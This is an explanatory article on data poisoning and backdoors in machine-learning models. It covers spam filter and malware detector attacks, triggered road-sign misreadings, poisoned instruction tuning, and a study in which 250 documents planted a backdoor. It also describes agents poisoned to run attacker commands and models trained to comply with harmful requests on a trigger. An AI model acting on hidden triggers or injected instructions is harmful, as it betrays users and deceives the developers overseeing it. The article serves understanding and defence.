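# What poisoned training data can do: malicious code, phishing links and wrong outputs in deployed AI systems

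## What data poisoning is and what attackers want from it

Data poisoning means deliberately putting harmful material in the data an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns from, so that the finished model behaves as an attacker wants. The material can be a photograph with the wrong label, a false medical article or a piece of insecure program code. Publishing something that the company training the model later collects may be enough, so an attacker does not have to break into the company. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), traces the first poisoning attacks to 2006, when the targets were programs that recognised computer worms. Poisoning is a greater risk now because models learn from much of the public web and some of them run commands on their users' computers.

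### How outside material reaches a model

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, its weights, and training is the process that sets them. The training program gives the model an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and nudges the weights so that the error shrinks. It does this across the whole dataset. For an email filter, an example is a message with the label "spam" or "not spam". For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, an example is a stretch of text, and the desired output is whatever comes next in it. If an attacker has supplied some of the examples, training tries to minimise this quantity:

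total error = errors on the clean examples + errors on the poisoned examples

The training algorithm processes poisoned and clean examples in the same way. When the two conflict, the model usually fits the clean ones because there are more of them. But poisoned examples often involve a topic or feature that rarely appears elsewhere in the data, in which case the model can fit both.

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, uses vast amounts of text or images, much of it from the web, where anyone can publish. *Data poisoning*, an overview by the security company Vectra AI, cites a 2023 finding that $60 would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. It also cites a 2025 experiment in which 250 documents made language models output gibberish.

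Fine-tuning is further training, after pretraining, on a smaller dataset that adapts the model to a task or a way of behaving. Developers buy these datasets, download them from sharing sites or hire labelling firms to produce them. According to MITRE's *Data*, an entry in a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, an attacker can poison a private dataset by changing the labels while the hired firm is producing them.

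Users supply training data too. Chatbot developers collect pairs of answers in which one is marked as better, and they train the model to favour answers like it, so corrupted pairs change what the model treats as a good answer. *3. Development-time threats*, from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes security guidance, points out that some models also keep learning from the data they receive in use. Vassilev and colleagues describe detectors that monitor an industrial plant for cyberattacks and need regular retraining because the plant's normal readings drift. An attacker who imitates the readings of corrupted sensors during retraining can teach the detector to overlook the real attack later.

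Many organisations start from an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and alter, instead of training one from scratch. They inherit whatever the last person to alter it put in. Katie Paxton-Fear, a security lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University, poisoned such a model in about an hour for less than $100, according to TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026). Attackers can sometimes reach private models too. Vectra AI cites a 2023 exercise that found over 8,000 misconfigured private software registries open to the internet. About 70% of them gave outsiders write access, and they held more than 1,000 AI models.

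### Untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and backdoors

The crudest aim is to make a model worse at everything. Vassilev and colleagues call this availability poisoning, because nobody can use a model that is bad enough. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* reports that some activists want this outcome for both models. The attack is hard to hide. Simply mislabeling examples may require changing a large share of the dataset, and developers usually notice because the model's scores drop on ordinary tests.

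Targeted poisoning makes a model produce wrong outputs for inputs the attacker has chosen, such as one person's photograph or questions about one company, without affecting its general performance. The attacker does not have to add anything to those inputs later. One variant targets a whole subpopulation, such as every record that shares certain features. Vassilev and colleagues consider targeted attacks very hard to defend against and cite an impossibility result for the subpopulation variant.

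A backdoor is learned behaviour that appears only when a particular feature, the trigger, is present in the input. A model with a backdoor amounts to a function with two cases, where x is the input:

F(x) = the attacker's output, if x contains the trigger

F(x) = the normal output, if it does not

A trigger can be a phrase, a patch in an image or, in one experiment that Vassilev and colleagues describe, a sound that listeners do not notice in live speech. They write that backdoor attacks are the only attacks in the literature that require control of the data both during training and when the model is in use. Somebody has to plant the association during training, and the trigger has to appear in a later input. The attacker can supply the trigger, but an ordinary user may also do so unknowingly if it is something people commonly type.

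Accuracy tests can miss a backdoor because developers run them on examples kept out of training, and when the testers do not know the trigger, normally few or none of those examples contain it. If a share p of the examples contains the trigger, the backdoor can lower the measured accuracy by at most p, so when p is zero or close to it, a poisoned model can get the same score as a clean one. CyberDefenders' *Data Poisoning*, a training company's glossary entry, ranks backdoors as the most dangerous type of poisoning for this reason. Inspecting the training data or the weights may not reveal the backdoor either. Vassilev and colleagues cite work showing that, without further assumptions about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

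Researchers who plant a backdoor themselves do know the trigger, and they can measure the attack directly:

attack success rate = test cases in which the model does what the attacker wanted ÷ all test cases of the attack

For a backdoor, every one of these test cases contains the trigger. The figure means little unless the reader also knows how often the same behaviour appears without the trigger and what the researchers counted as a success. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes how researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic poisoned an agent, a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands. The attack success rate was 92.7%, and the backdoor never activated on ordinary requests. But the researchers drew 32 responses to each test prompt and counted a success if any one of them contained the attacker's command. The average rate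 for a single response could therefore lie anywhere between about 3% and 92.7%.

### What falls outside the definition

Standard-setting bodies define data poisoning differently. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish data poisoning, in which an adversary controls part of the training data by inserting or modifying examples, from model poisoning, in which the adversary controls the model and its parameters. OWASP puts both under one heading. Its *LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* covered the manipulation of pretraining data, fine-tuning data and embedding data (text in the numerical form that software uses to search by meaning). OWASP (2026) replaced that edition in August, and the current entry, as Vectra AI quotes it, also includes accidents, since it extends to cases where "an adversary (or unsafe process) manipulates data or model artifacts".

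OWASP now ranks poisoning fifth among ten risks to applications that use language models, down from fourth. The ranking mostly measures concern. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that a vote of practitioners carries three-quarters of the weight and recorded incidents the rest. Vectra AI searched the main industry surveys for a figure on how often poisoning happens and found none.

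A broad category is suitable for a checklist, but anyone tracing a particular harm to its cause has to distinguish poisoning from several similar problems, because the remedies differ.

**Contamination** is harmful material in training data that nobody has been shown to have put there to influence a model. For example, a scammer puts up a fake payment site to rob its visitors, a crawler adds the page to a training set, and a chatbot later writes code that contacts the site. One chatbot user has already lost the key to a cryptocurrency wallet because of code that contacted a scam site. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues similarly distinguish imperfect data curation from intentional poisoning. The victim may be unable to tell contamination from poisoning, and an investigator who has only the model's output often can't either.

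A **hallucination** is a false statement, link or name that a model makes up without anyone having planted it. In a hypothetical example from Invicti, an assistant reviewing a company's code reports a critical flaw that does not exist, and an engineer loses three hours to it. Attackers can exploit hallucinations without tampering with the training data. Coding assistants invent plausible names for software packages, and HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* describes how attackers register those names in advance and publish malicious code under them.

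**Prompt injection** hides instructions in material that a model reads while in use, and leaves the model's weights unchanged. OWASP's *2. Input threats* treats it as an attack on the input of a deployed system. In August 2026, researchers at the hacking conference DEF CON showed that text in the fields of a computer log could steer an AI agent that read the log later. Vectra AI says the researchers reported a 90% success rate against one coding agent.

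Poisoning is better distinguished from prompt injection by what it takes to undo the damage than by how long the effect lasts. An injected instruction can also persist, in an agent's stored memory or in a collection of documents that the model searches before it answers, and affect every later user. Vectra AI counts such cases as poisoning, including an experiment in which five malicious texts for each target question, in a collection of millions, produced the attacker's answer 90% of the time. Deleting those texts repairs the search system, but a model that has learned from poisoned data may need to be retrained on clean data or replaced.

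**Direct editing of weights** changes a model without changing its training data. The standard example is PoisonGPT, a language model that its makers altered with precise edits and uploaded to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and datasets, to show how it could spread targeted misinformation. *Data & Model Poisoning*, an online guide to testing for such attacks, groups it with data poisoning, and the result is much the same for the person who downloads the model. The difference matters to defenders because screening the training data would not have caught the edits.

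**Malware in a model file** is ordinary malicious software distributed with a model. Some model file formats can run code when loaded, before the model produces any output. In May 2026 the security company HiddenLayer reported a Hugging Face repository whose loading program installed software that stole browser passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository had reached first place in the site's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours. Datasets can also carry malware. In July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed that a malicious dataset had run code on one of its own machines. Vectra AI rightly distinguishes this from poisoning, because the attack did not require a model to learn anything.

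### What attackers want the model to produce

Vassilev and colleagues group attacks by what they compromise: the system's availability, its integrity (whether it does what its owners intended) or the privacy of its data. For generative models, they list backdoors under both integrity and privacy, since a backdoor can make a model produce false output or leak private data. This grouping is sensible for a security team, but to see who gets hurt, it helps more to ask what the model outputs and what has to happen next for that output to cause harm.

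| What the model produces | What the attacker gains | Who must act before harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| A label | A filter lets a bad file or message through, or blocks a good one | Often nobody at the filter, which applies the label automatically; the recipient may still have to open the file |
| An answer | A false belief about a medicine, a product or an event | The reader, who must believe the answer and act on it |
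| A link | A visitor to a page that the attacker controls | The user, who must follow the link and usually enter a password or make a payment |
| Code | A vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can exploit) or a malicious instruction inside someone's program | The programmer, who must accept the code and run or release it; a vulnerability also needs an attacker to exploit it |
| An action | A command run on the victim's computer, or private data sent out | Nobody, if the agent works without approval; otherwise the person who approves the step |

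An attacker who only wants the model to be useless has no particular output in mind and does not fit in the table.

Whenever a person has to act on the model's output, they have a chance to catch the error, but they are less likely to catch it if they are used to trusting the tool. The person who acts is also not always the one harmed. For example, a programmer may accept insecure code that never affects them but harms the customers who use the finished program.

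If a poisoned model can take actions as well as write text, it can do harm without anyone first being persuaded to act on its output. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft's security researchers, discusses how poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead coding agents to run an attacker's code. The limits on the damage then lie mostly outside the model, in the tools the agent has, the permissions on the account it uses and whether a person has to approve irreversible steps.

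The categories in the table also overlap more as companies automate more of their work. A link is harmless until someone follows it, but a browsing agent may follow it unprompted. A wrong answer that a doctor would have questioned can go directly to another program that acts on it.

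## Spam filters, malware detectors and image classifiers that give the wrong label

A classifier is a model that sorts its input into one of a few categories, such as "spam" or "not spam". Poisoning can cause errors in either direction, so a spam filter might let spam through or block legitimate email. Classifiers were the earliest targets of data poisoning. Most of what researchers know about attacks on them comes from the laboratory, and there is less public evidence from deployed systems. Google has described repeated attempts to mislead Gmail's spam filter, and in 2020 someone flooded a virus-sharing site with near-copies of one piece of ransomware.

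### Spam filters

In the early 2000s many spam filters learned from word counts. These Bayesian filters, named after the rule of probability behind them, give every word a score:

score of a word = share of spam containing it ÷ (share of spam containing it + share of legitimate mail containing it)

A score near 1 indicates spam and a score near 0 legitimate mail. The filter combines the scores of the most informative words into a score for the whole message.

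Spammers soon tried to exploit the arithmetic by padding their messages with innocent words. People called this "Bayesian poisoning", although much of it did not affect the filter's training. At a spam conference at MIT in 2004, the programmer John Graham-Cumming reported that only 0.04% of messages padded with random words were delivered. He found a small set of words that worked, but only after sending 10,000 messages to a single user and tracking which ones arrived. The same year, Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, tested poisoning of the training data by adding common English words to the spam that a filter learned from. The filter then discarded more legitimate mail, which has no obvious benefit for a spammer. Of the messages it labelled as spam, the share that really were spam fell from 84% to 67% in one test and from 94% to 84% in another.

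Four years later, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), showed why a spammer might want a filter to block real mail. If enough of it disappears into the spam folder, the user turns the filter off and sees all the spam. Their target was SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrained it regularly on incoming mail and that the attacker could only send email. The attack worked even though the organisation correctly labelled every attack message as spam, because the messages contained tens of thousands of words that also appear in normal correspondence.

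Suppose a mailbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and a client's name appears in ten of the legitimate messages and in no spam. The name's spam score is 0. If 100 attack messages containing the name are added to the spam, the name appears in about 2% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, and its score rises to 0.91 (ignoring a correction that SpamBayes applies to rarely seen words). If the attack messages also contained a common word that began in 10% of legitimate mail and 1% of spam, that word's score would rise only from 0.09 to 0.23. The attack therefore does the most damage to the scores of names, jargon and slang, the words that best identify a person's real mail.

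In the experiment, which used a public collection of about 92,000 emails, the attacker controlled 1% of a training set of 10,000 messages. The filter then misclassified 36% of legitimate mail, while the effect on spam was marginal. The 1% figure understates the size of the attack because the attack messages were very long. At 2% of the messages, they contained between six and seven times as many words as the rest of the mailbox. An operator who checked message length would probably have noticed, though Nelson and colleagues point out that an attacker could adapt to such a check.

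They also tried to block one particular email, as a contractor might do to stop a rival's bid from arriving. The attacker had to guess some of the email's words in advance. With 300 attack messages sent to a mailbox of 5,000, an attacker who guessed 30% of the words changed the label on 60% of the targeted emails. This attack is more worrying than the first because people are less likely to notice one missing email they didn't know about than the loss of a third of their mail.

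Spammers have tried to get their mail past Gmail's filter by corrupting the labels it learns from. Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder is not spam, and the filter learns from those reports. Elie Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge amounts of their own spam as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. This is good evidence that criminals try to poison deployed classifiers, but it doesn't show how well they succeed, because Bursztein does not give the share of the training data that the spammers controlled or say whether any extra spam got through.

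Some providers don't let users label the training data. On its research site, Securelist, the security company Kaspersky describes a model trained on message headers labeled by the company's existing anti-spam engine. A spammer can still send messages that end up in the training data, but would have to fool that engine to get them mislabeled.

### How a backdoor can disappear in an accuracy score

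The SpamBayes attack was loud. A backdoor can be almost silent, because so few inputs contain the trigger.

Suppose, in an invented example, that a filter with a backdoor handles 10,000 messages. Ten of them are spam carrying the trigger, and all ten get through. The attack success rate is 100%. Yet the backdoor cannot have added more than ten errors:

largest possible fall in accuracy = 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.1 percentage points

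If the filter would otherwise have been right 98% of the time, it is now right at least 97.9% of the time. Accuracy falls by less if the filter would have missed some of the ten messages anyway. If it would have missed four of them, for example, accuracy falls by 0.06 percentage points.

An operator is unlikely to notice a change this small. Even without an attack, a 98% filter's measured accuracy on a random sample of 10,000 messages typically differs from its true value by about 0.14 points. The ten extra errors are mixed in with 200 ordinary ones. The operator also doesn't know the correct label of most live messages, and learns about mistakes mainly when users complain.

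Accuracy also counts every message equally, even though ten missed advertisements are a nuisance and ten fake invoices sent to a finance department could cost a company a lot of money.

### Malware detectors

*Trident* (2026), a paper on malware detection, describes how malware developers submit early versions of their programs to public scanning sites and rewrite the code until nothing detects it. Detectors gradually lose accuracy as a result, so the companies that sell them have to keep labelling new files and retraining. Each round of retraining gives an attacker another opportunity to poison the training data, especially when, as *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026) points out, the new files come from crowdsourced feeds.

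One such feed, VirusTotal, has already received suspicious samples. Anyone can upload a file to the site and have many antivirus programs scan it, and security companies use the results. In 2020 researchers at McAfee noticed an unusual rise in reports of one ransomware family. According to MITRE's record of the incident, they traced it to a batch of samples that had arrived within a short time. The samples all had the same creation time, and their code was between 74% and 98% similar. Someone had used a tool to turn one original into many variants. Several security vendors began classifying the samples as that ransomware, even though most of the samples would not run.

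MITRE classes the case as poisoning of the data that detectors learn from. The record supports the narrower conclusion that an unknown person could get a batch of misleading files into a shared pool and have vendors accept them. Nobody established the person's motive, and the record describes no victims and gives no figures showing that any detector became worse at recognising other files.

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) is a laboratory study of how an attacker could deliberately poison a malware detector. An attacker can upload files to a platform that supplies training data but cannot choose their labels, because a pool of antivirus programs assigns them. The attacker in the study therefore uploads harmless programs that contain a hidden pattern. The antivirus programs correctly label them harmless, and a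 detector trained on them learns to treat the pattern as a sign of safety. The attacker later puts the same pattern into real malware. Researchers call this a clean-label attack because every poisoned example has the right label, so checking the labels would not reveal it.

The team tested it on a public dataset with 600,000 training files, half of them malicious. They poisoned 6,000 files, or 1%, then added the pattern to malware that an unpoisoned detector had recognised every time. In the strongest attack on a detector built from decision trees, the detection rate fell from 100% to under 3%, while accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average. With only 0.25% of the files poisoned, the detector still caught less than half of the marked malware. A neural network resisted better, but enlarging the pattern reduced its detection rate to about 5% and then below 1%.

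Those figures are for an attacker who can change any of the 2,351 measured properties of a file. Careless changes break real programs, and the team found only 17 properties that their tool could change safely. When they limited the attacker to those and denied access to the target detector, the two detectors caught 55% and 57% of the marked malware. A still weaker attacker, who saw a fifth of the training data and used a pattern chosen to blend in, lowered detection by about 11 percentage points with 1% of the files poisoned and by about 40 with 4%. Only 61% to 66% of the marked samples kept their malicious function.

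So the realistic result is closer to half of the malware getting through than to nearly all of it. That would still be useful to a criminal who sends out thousands of files. Getting past the detector would not guarantee an infection, because the detectors in the study examine a file before it runs, and a security product may also watch what a program does once it starts. The team left detectors that combine the two methods for later work.

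Work from 2026 mostly refines the result. *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* takes it as established that the attacks can work, and examines how the choice of pattern affects both their success and the chance that a defender finds the poisoned files. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) studied drift detectors, which the older experiment left out. A drift detector is a second model that companies can run to flag files unlike those the main detector learned from. They found that attacks designed for malware classifiers work differently against drift detectors. The weakness that Severi and colleagues identified still exists, but their percentages can't be assumed to hold for a product that uses both models.

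### Road signs

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, trained a system to find and recognise American road signs in pictures from a car-mounted camera. They gave it a backdoor that made it read a stop sign with a small sticker on it as a speed-limit sign. A self-driving car that acted on that label could drive through a junction without stopping and injure someone.

Gu and colleagues assumed a more powerful attacker than the one who uploads files to VirusTotal. Their attacker controls the whole training process, because the customer pays an outside firm to train a model or downloads a ready-made one. The researchers planted the backdoor by poisoning the data with copies of training pictures that had the sticker and the wrong label.

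Three models, each trained with a different sticker, classified between 90% and 94% of the marked stop signs as speed-limit signs. On ordinary pictures, their average accuracy was between 87% and 90%, compared with 90% for a clean model. A customer who checked only the average would probably have accepted all three. One of them recognised just 76% of ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88% for the clean model, although its average was only three points lower. Checking accuracy for each type of sign might have exposed that model, but it would have done little to expose the other two.

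The researchers also stuck a note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it. The model classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. The test used one photograph of one sign, whereas a moving vehicle's camera would capture the sign repeatedly, from changing distances and angles, and the vehicle might have other information about the junction.

A vandal probably wouldn't bother with a backdoor, because there are easier ways to mislead a self-driving car. Nick Frosst, a researcher at Google Brain, said of a related kind of attack that taking down a stop sign is a much easier way to make the car miss it. McAfee's researchers misled a camera system that Tesla had once used by putting a two-inch strip of tape on a speed-limit sign, without altering the training data. A backdoor would better suit a patient attacker, since the same sticker would work on any stop sign and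 against every car that used the model, while human drivers would see only a stop sign with a sticker on it.

The experiment shows that an image model can learn such a rule without losing much accuracy on other images. The percentages come from a 2017 system that distinguished three types of sign, and they do not measure the risk in today's cars.

### Language models that judge text

Companies can also use language models as classifiers, for example to decide whether a comment is abusive. Unlike a conventional filter, which does one task, a language model can do many. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* that poisoning the training data for a few tasks also affected others.

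Researchers fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. Half the datasets were for classifying texts as positive or negative, and half for classifying them as toxic or not. The researchers added between 20 and 400 poisoned examples to five of the datasets to teach the models to associate a chosen phrase with a favourable label. They then tested the models on thirteen tasks that were not in their training data, including detecting hate speech, insults and obscenity. Every test text was negative or abusive and contained the phrase. With enough poisoned examples, models with 3 billion and 11 billion weights gave the favourable label in nearly 100% of cases, averaged over the thirteen tasks. Their accuracy on ordinary text did not change.

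If the trigger were a person's name, ordinary users would activate the backdoor themselves by writing the name. A moderation system with this backdoor would allow threats against that person while still catching threats against everyone else. The person threatened might find it hard to convince the operator that anything was wrong.

Larger models were easier to poison. With 100 poisoned examples, the 3-billion-weight model made more than twice as many of the intended errors as one with 770 million. This trend may not hold for current moderation systems, because the models were small by today's standards and their training sets were so small that 100 examples made up about 2% of the data. In a fine-tuning set of a million examples, the same 100 would be 0.01%. It is unclear from the experiment whether the number of poisoned examples or their share of the data matters more. The near-perfect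 score comes from examples with deliberately wrong labels, which a careful reviewer could catch. Wan and colleagues showed that correctly labelled examples, which would pass such a review, can work too.

### What retraining checks and data review achieve

The simplest check is to compare each newly trained model with the previous one before releasing it. Bursztein recommends running both on the same traffic and keeping a fixed set of known attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly. Either check would very likely have caught the first SpamBayes attack, since the filter suddenly began rejecting a third of legitimate mail. Neither is likely to reveal a backdoor unless the test messages include the trigger.

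A stricter version tests every training example separately. Nelson and colleagues trained small filters with and without each new message and discarded any message that made the results clearly worse. In a preliminary test, this removed all the word-stuffed attack messages and no ordinary spam. It failed against the attack on a single future email, because those messages did not visibly worsen the filtering of mail already in the mailbox. The team also adjusted the score at which the filter calls something spam. This protected most of the legitimate mail, but the filter then marked almost all spam as "unsure", so the user had to sort it by hand.

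Reviewers can also check training data for examples that are unusually similar to one another or unusually different from the rest. Severi and colleagues tried three such methods on their poisoned malware data. The most successful, isolation forest, picks out points that are easy to separate from all the others. The table shows its results against two attacks limited to the 17 safe properties. One attack used a pattern of rare values, and the other copied combinations common in harmless software.

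| Detector | Pattern | Marked malware caught before review | Poisoned files removed, out of 6,000 | Other harmless files removed | Marked malware caught after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision trees | Rare values | 59.4% | 6,000 | 11,184 | 99.2% |
| Decision trees | Common values | 83.2% | 204 | 8,927 | 83.7% |
| Neural network | Rare values | 41.0% | 6,000 | 14,512 | Over 99.9% |
| Neural network | Common values | 84.6% | 175 | 13,289 | 80.3% |

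Reviewing the data almost completely undid the attack that used rare values, but also removed a few per cent of the good data. It had almost no effect on the attack whose pattern blended in, and made the result slightly worse for the neural network. Another method raised the neural network's figure to 96.9%, but it threw out 45,000 harmless files and left most of the poisoned ones.

However, the blended pattern was already a much weaker attack, and detectors still caught more than four-fifths of the malware that carried it. Data review therefore has some value even when it misses the poison, because it pushes attackers towards less effective methods. But the pattern was weak only when the attacker could change very little about a file. When the attacker could freely choose which properties to use, it was highly effective against the neural network. The good results in the table also depend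 on the defender correctly guessing which properties to check. They came from applying the method to the 32 properties that mattered most to the detector. When applied to all 2,351, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

For language models, Wan and colleagues filtered out the training examples that the model fit worst, which are often mislabeled. This removed many poisoned examples but also a moderate amount of good data. Using a smaller model or training it for less time also weakened the backdoor but reduced the model's overall accuracy. They judged that all these measures gave only moderate protection.

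Someone who has already downloaded a suspect model can retrain it on clean data. Gu and colleagues tested this by adapting their American road-sign model to Swedish signs, retraining only its final layers. The new model correctly identified about 75% of ordinary Swedish signs and 62% of signs with the sticker. A clean model scored 70% on the same marked signs, so the backdoor had survived in a weaker form, which made errors more common but no longer turned one particular sign into another. The loss of 25 percentage points for which the paper is often remembered comes from a version in which the attacker also strengthened the backdoor by editing the model's weights by hand. That edit lowered accuracy on ordinary signs to 68%, which a careful user might question.

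Unlike these methods, which try to recognise bad data or repair its effects, Gmail's other defence limits each user's influence on the training data. Bursztein advises capping the number of examples any one user can contribute, or giving each further report from the same user less weight, so that a small group cannot supply a large part of the data. A spammer can get around the limit by buying more accounts, which Bursztein says are sold on busy black markets. That makes poisoning more expensive, which may be enough to deter a spammer whose profit on each message is tiny. The limit would be less effective against an attacker who needs only a few hundred examples and has one valuable target.

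## The experiment in which 250 documents made models output gibberish

The experiments on classifiers left open whether an attacker needs a certain number of poisoned examples or a certain share of the data. The difference matters most in pretraining, where even 0.1% of the data can be more than a hundred million words. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (October 2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues reported a test on 72 language models they had trained from scratch. With 250 poisoned documents, they could plant a simple backdoor in every size of model they tried, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much text as the smallest. Most of the team worked at the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) or the Alan Turing Institute.

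### What the team trained and measured

The models had 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights, or parameters. The team trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) per weight. It also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the datasets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. Each dataset contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions, and the team trained three models for every combination of model size, dataset size and number of poisoned documents.

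The poisoned documents taught the models to output random text after a trigger phrase. The team chose this behaviour because they could measure it straight after pretraining, whereas many other backdoors show up only once someone has fine-tuned the model for a task such as writing code. Their measure was perplexity, which describes how unpredictable a text is:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each token)

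Text with a perplexity of 20 is about as hard to predict as a series of random picks from 20 equally likely tokens. Each model continued 300 passages, once with the trigger and once without. The team counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised the average perplexity by more than 50, because text had visibly degraded at that point. This average does not show what share of the 300 triggered outputs were useless, as an attack success rate would.

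The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents and worked at every size with 250. The table gives approximate results from late in training for the models trained on 20 tokens per weight, read from charts that Anthropic published.

| Weights | Training tokens | Rise in perplexity, 250 documents | Share of tokens that were poisoned | Documents that would make up 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
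| 600 million | 12 billion | 240 | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 410–520 | 0.001% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 400–500 | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 400–500 | 0.00016% | 155,000 |

The smallest model was the least affected. With 500 documents, the four model sizes gave similar results, and by the end of training, perplexity had risen by between about 355 and 460 in all of them. In the 7-billion and 13-billion models, the trigger had little effect until roughly the hundredth poisoned document, and then perplexity climbed steeply. The minimum number of documents needed is therefore probably below 250, but the team tested nothing between 100 and 250.

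### Why a fixed number differs from a fixed share

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so their share of the largest model's data was:

250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens

420,000 ÷ 260,000,000,000 = 0.0000016, or 0.00016%

That is about one token in 620,000. Earlier experiments had usually assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed 0.1%, they would have to plant about 7,100 documents to poison the smallest model in the table and 155,000 to poison the largest, so a bigger dataset would help protect a model. But if 250 documents are enough for either model, a bigger dataset doesn't give that protection, and it may even help attackers because it draws on more websites where they could publish.

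Clean text does little to remove this kind of backdoor because the trigger hardly ever appears in it. Larger models also learn from fewer examples, which could offset the extra clean text. The main series of runs cannot separate these two effects because the model and the dataset grew together. The runs with half and twice the usual data can separate them, at least for the smaller models. In those models, the backdoor appeared after roughly the same number of poisoned documents, even though the amount of clean text varied fourfold.

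Souly and colleagues also tested a second behaviour. They resumed the pretraining of an existing model with 6.9 billion weights and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share between 0.1% and 5%, and whether the attack worked still depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

The researchers found a similar pattern in fine-tuning. In one experiment, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight chatbot model, to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples required. In another experiment, they trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo to switch to German. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety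 examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

The number of poisoned examples needed is nearly constant, but it grows slightly with the size of the dataset. In a formula the team fitted to the GPT-3.5-turbo results, it grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the dataset's size, so going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples raises it by about a sixth. Other factors matter more: when the team changed how strongly each training step adjusted the weights, the number needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90.

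Adding more clean data can even make an attack work. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that poisoned examples with little effect on their own can create a backdoor once a developer adds clean examples that contrast with them.

The rule does not extend to an attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured how much poisoned pretraining data reduced the quality of models on ordinary text, and found that the damage depended on the share:

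relative rise in perplexity ≈ C × (poisoned share)^a

C and a vary with the model's size and the length of training. An attacker of this kind has to outweigh the influence of the clean data across every topic, while a backdoor has to do so only where the trigger appears.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) analysed a single artificial neuron simple enough to solve exactly. If an attacker cuts the poisoned share of the training data a hundredfold, the trigger must change the input ten times as much when the neuron cannot learn new features of its input, but only about three times as much when it can. This helps to explain why backdoors can work with a tiny share of poisoned data. However, the attack in this model still gets harder as the share falls, so the result does not fully explain why a fixed number of poisoned documents would be enough.

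### What a denial of service would mean for a business

A denial-of-service attack stops people from using a service, usually by flooding it with traffic. A model with a backdoor can have the same effect by returning useless output whenever the trigger appears. Anthropic gives the example of someone who puts the trigger on certain websites so that models can't use pages retrieved from those sites.

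An insurer might use a poisoned model to sort and answer emails about claims. The model passes the insurer's tests and works well for months. Then someone sends several thousand emails containing the trigger. The model returns nonsense for each one, so staff have to take over and genuine claimants wait longer. If replies go out without review, some customers receive the nonsense. If the software combines many emails into one request, a single trigger could spoil the output for the whole batch.

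This could be expensive, and dangerous at a hospital with no other way to do the work, but the insurer would notice almost at once. Its engineers could look for a phrase the failed emails shared and block it, or switch to another model. They could also detect the failure automatically by measuring perplexity, which in the larger models was below about 30 for ordinary output and rose by hundreds with the trigger.

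Gibberish is also unlikely to mislead anyone. A patient can't follow dosage advice made of random characters, and a programmer won't release code that doesn't run. Harms such as bad medical advice or insecure code require fluent output that looks normal to the reader and would also pass a perplexity check. The figure of 250 documents therefore comes from one of the mildest and most noticeable behaviors an attacker could cause in a model.

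### Larger models and more complex behaviour

Souly and colleagues' largest model was much smaller than today's leading ones, as *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) points out. If a developer trained a model on 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% of that data would be about 6 million documents as long as those in the experiment. The experiment suggests that an attacker would need far fewer, but it does not show that 250 would be enough. Anthropic says it is unclear how far the trend will hold as models grow.

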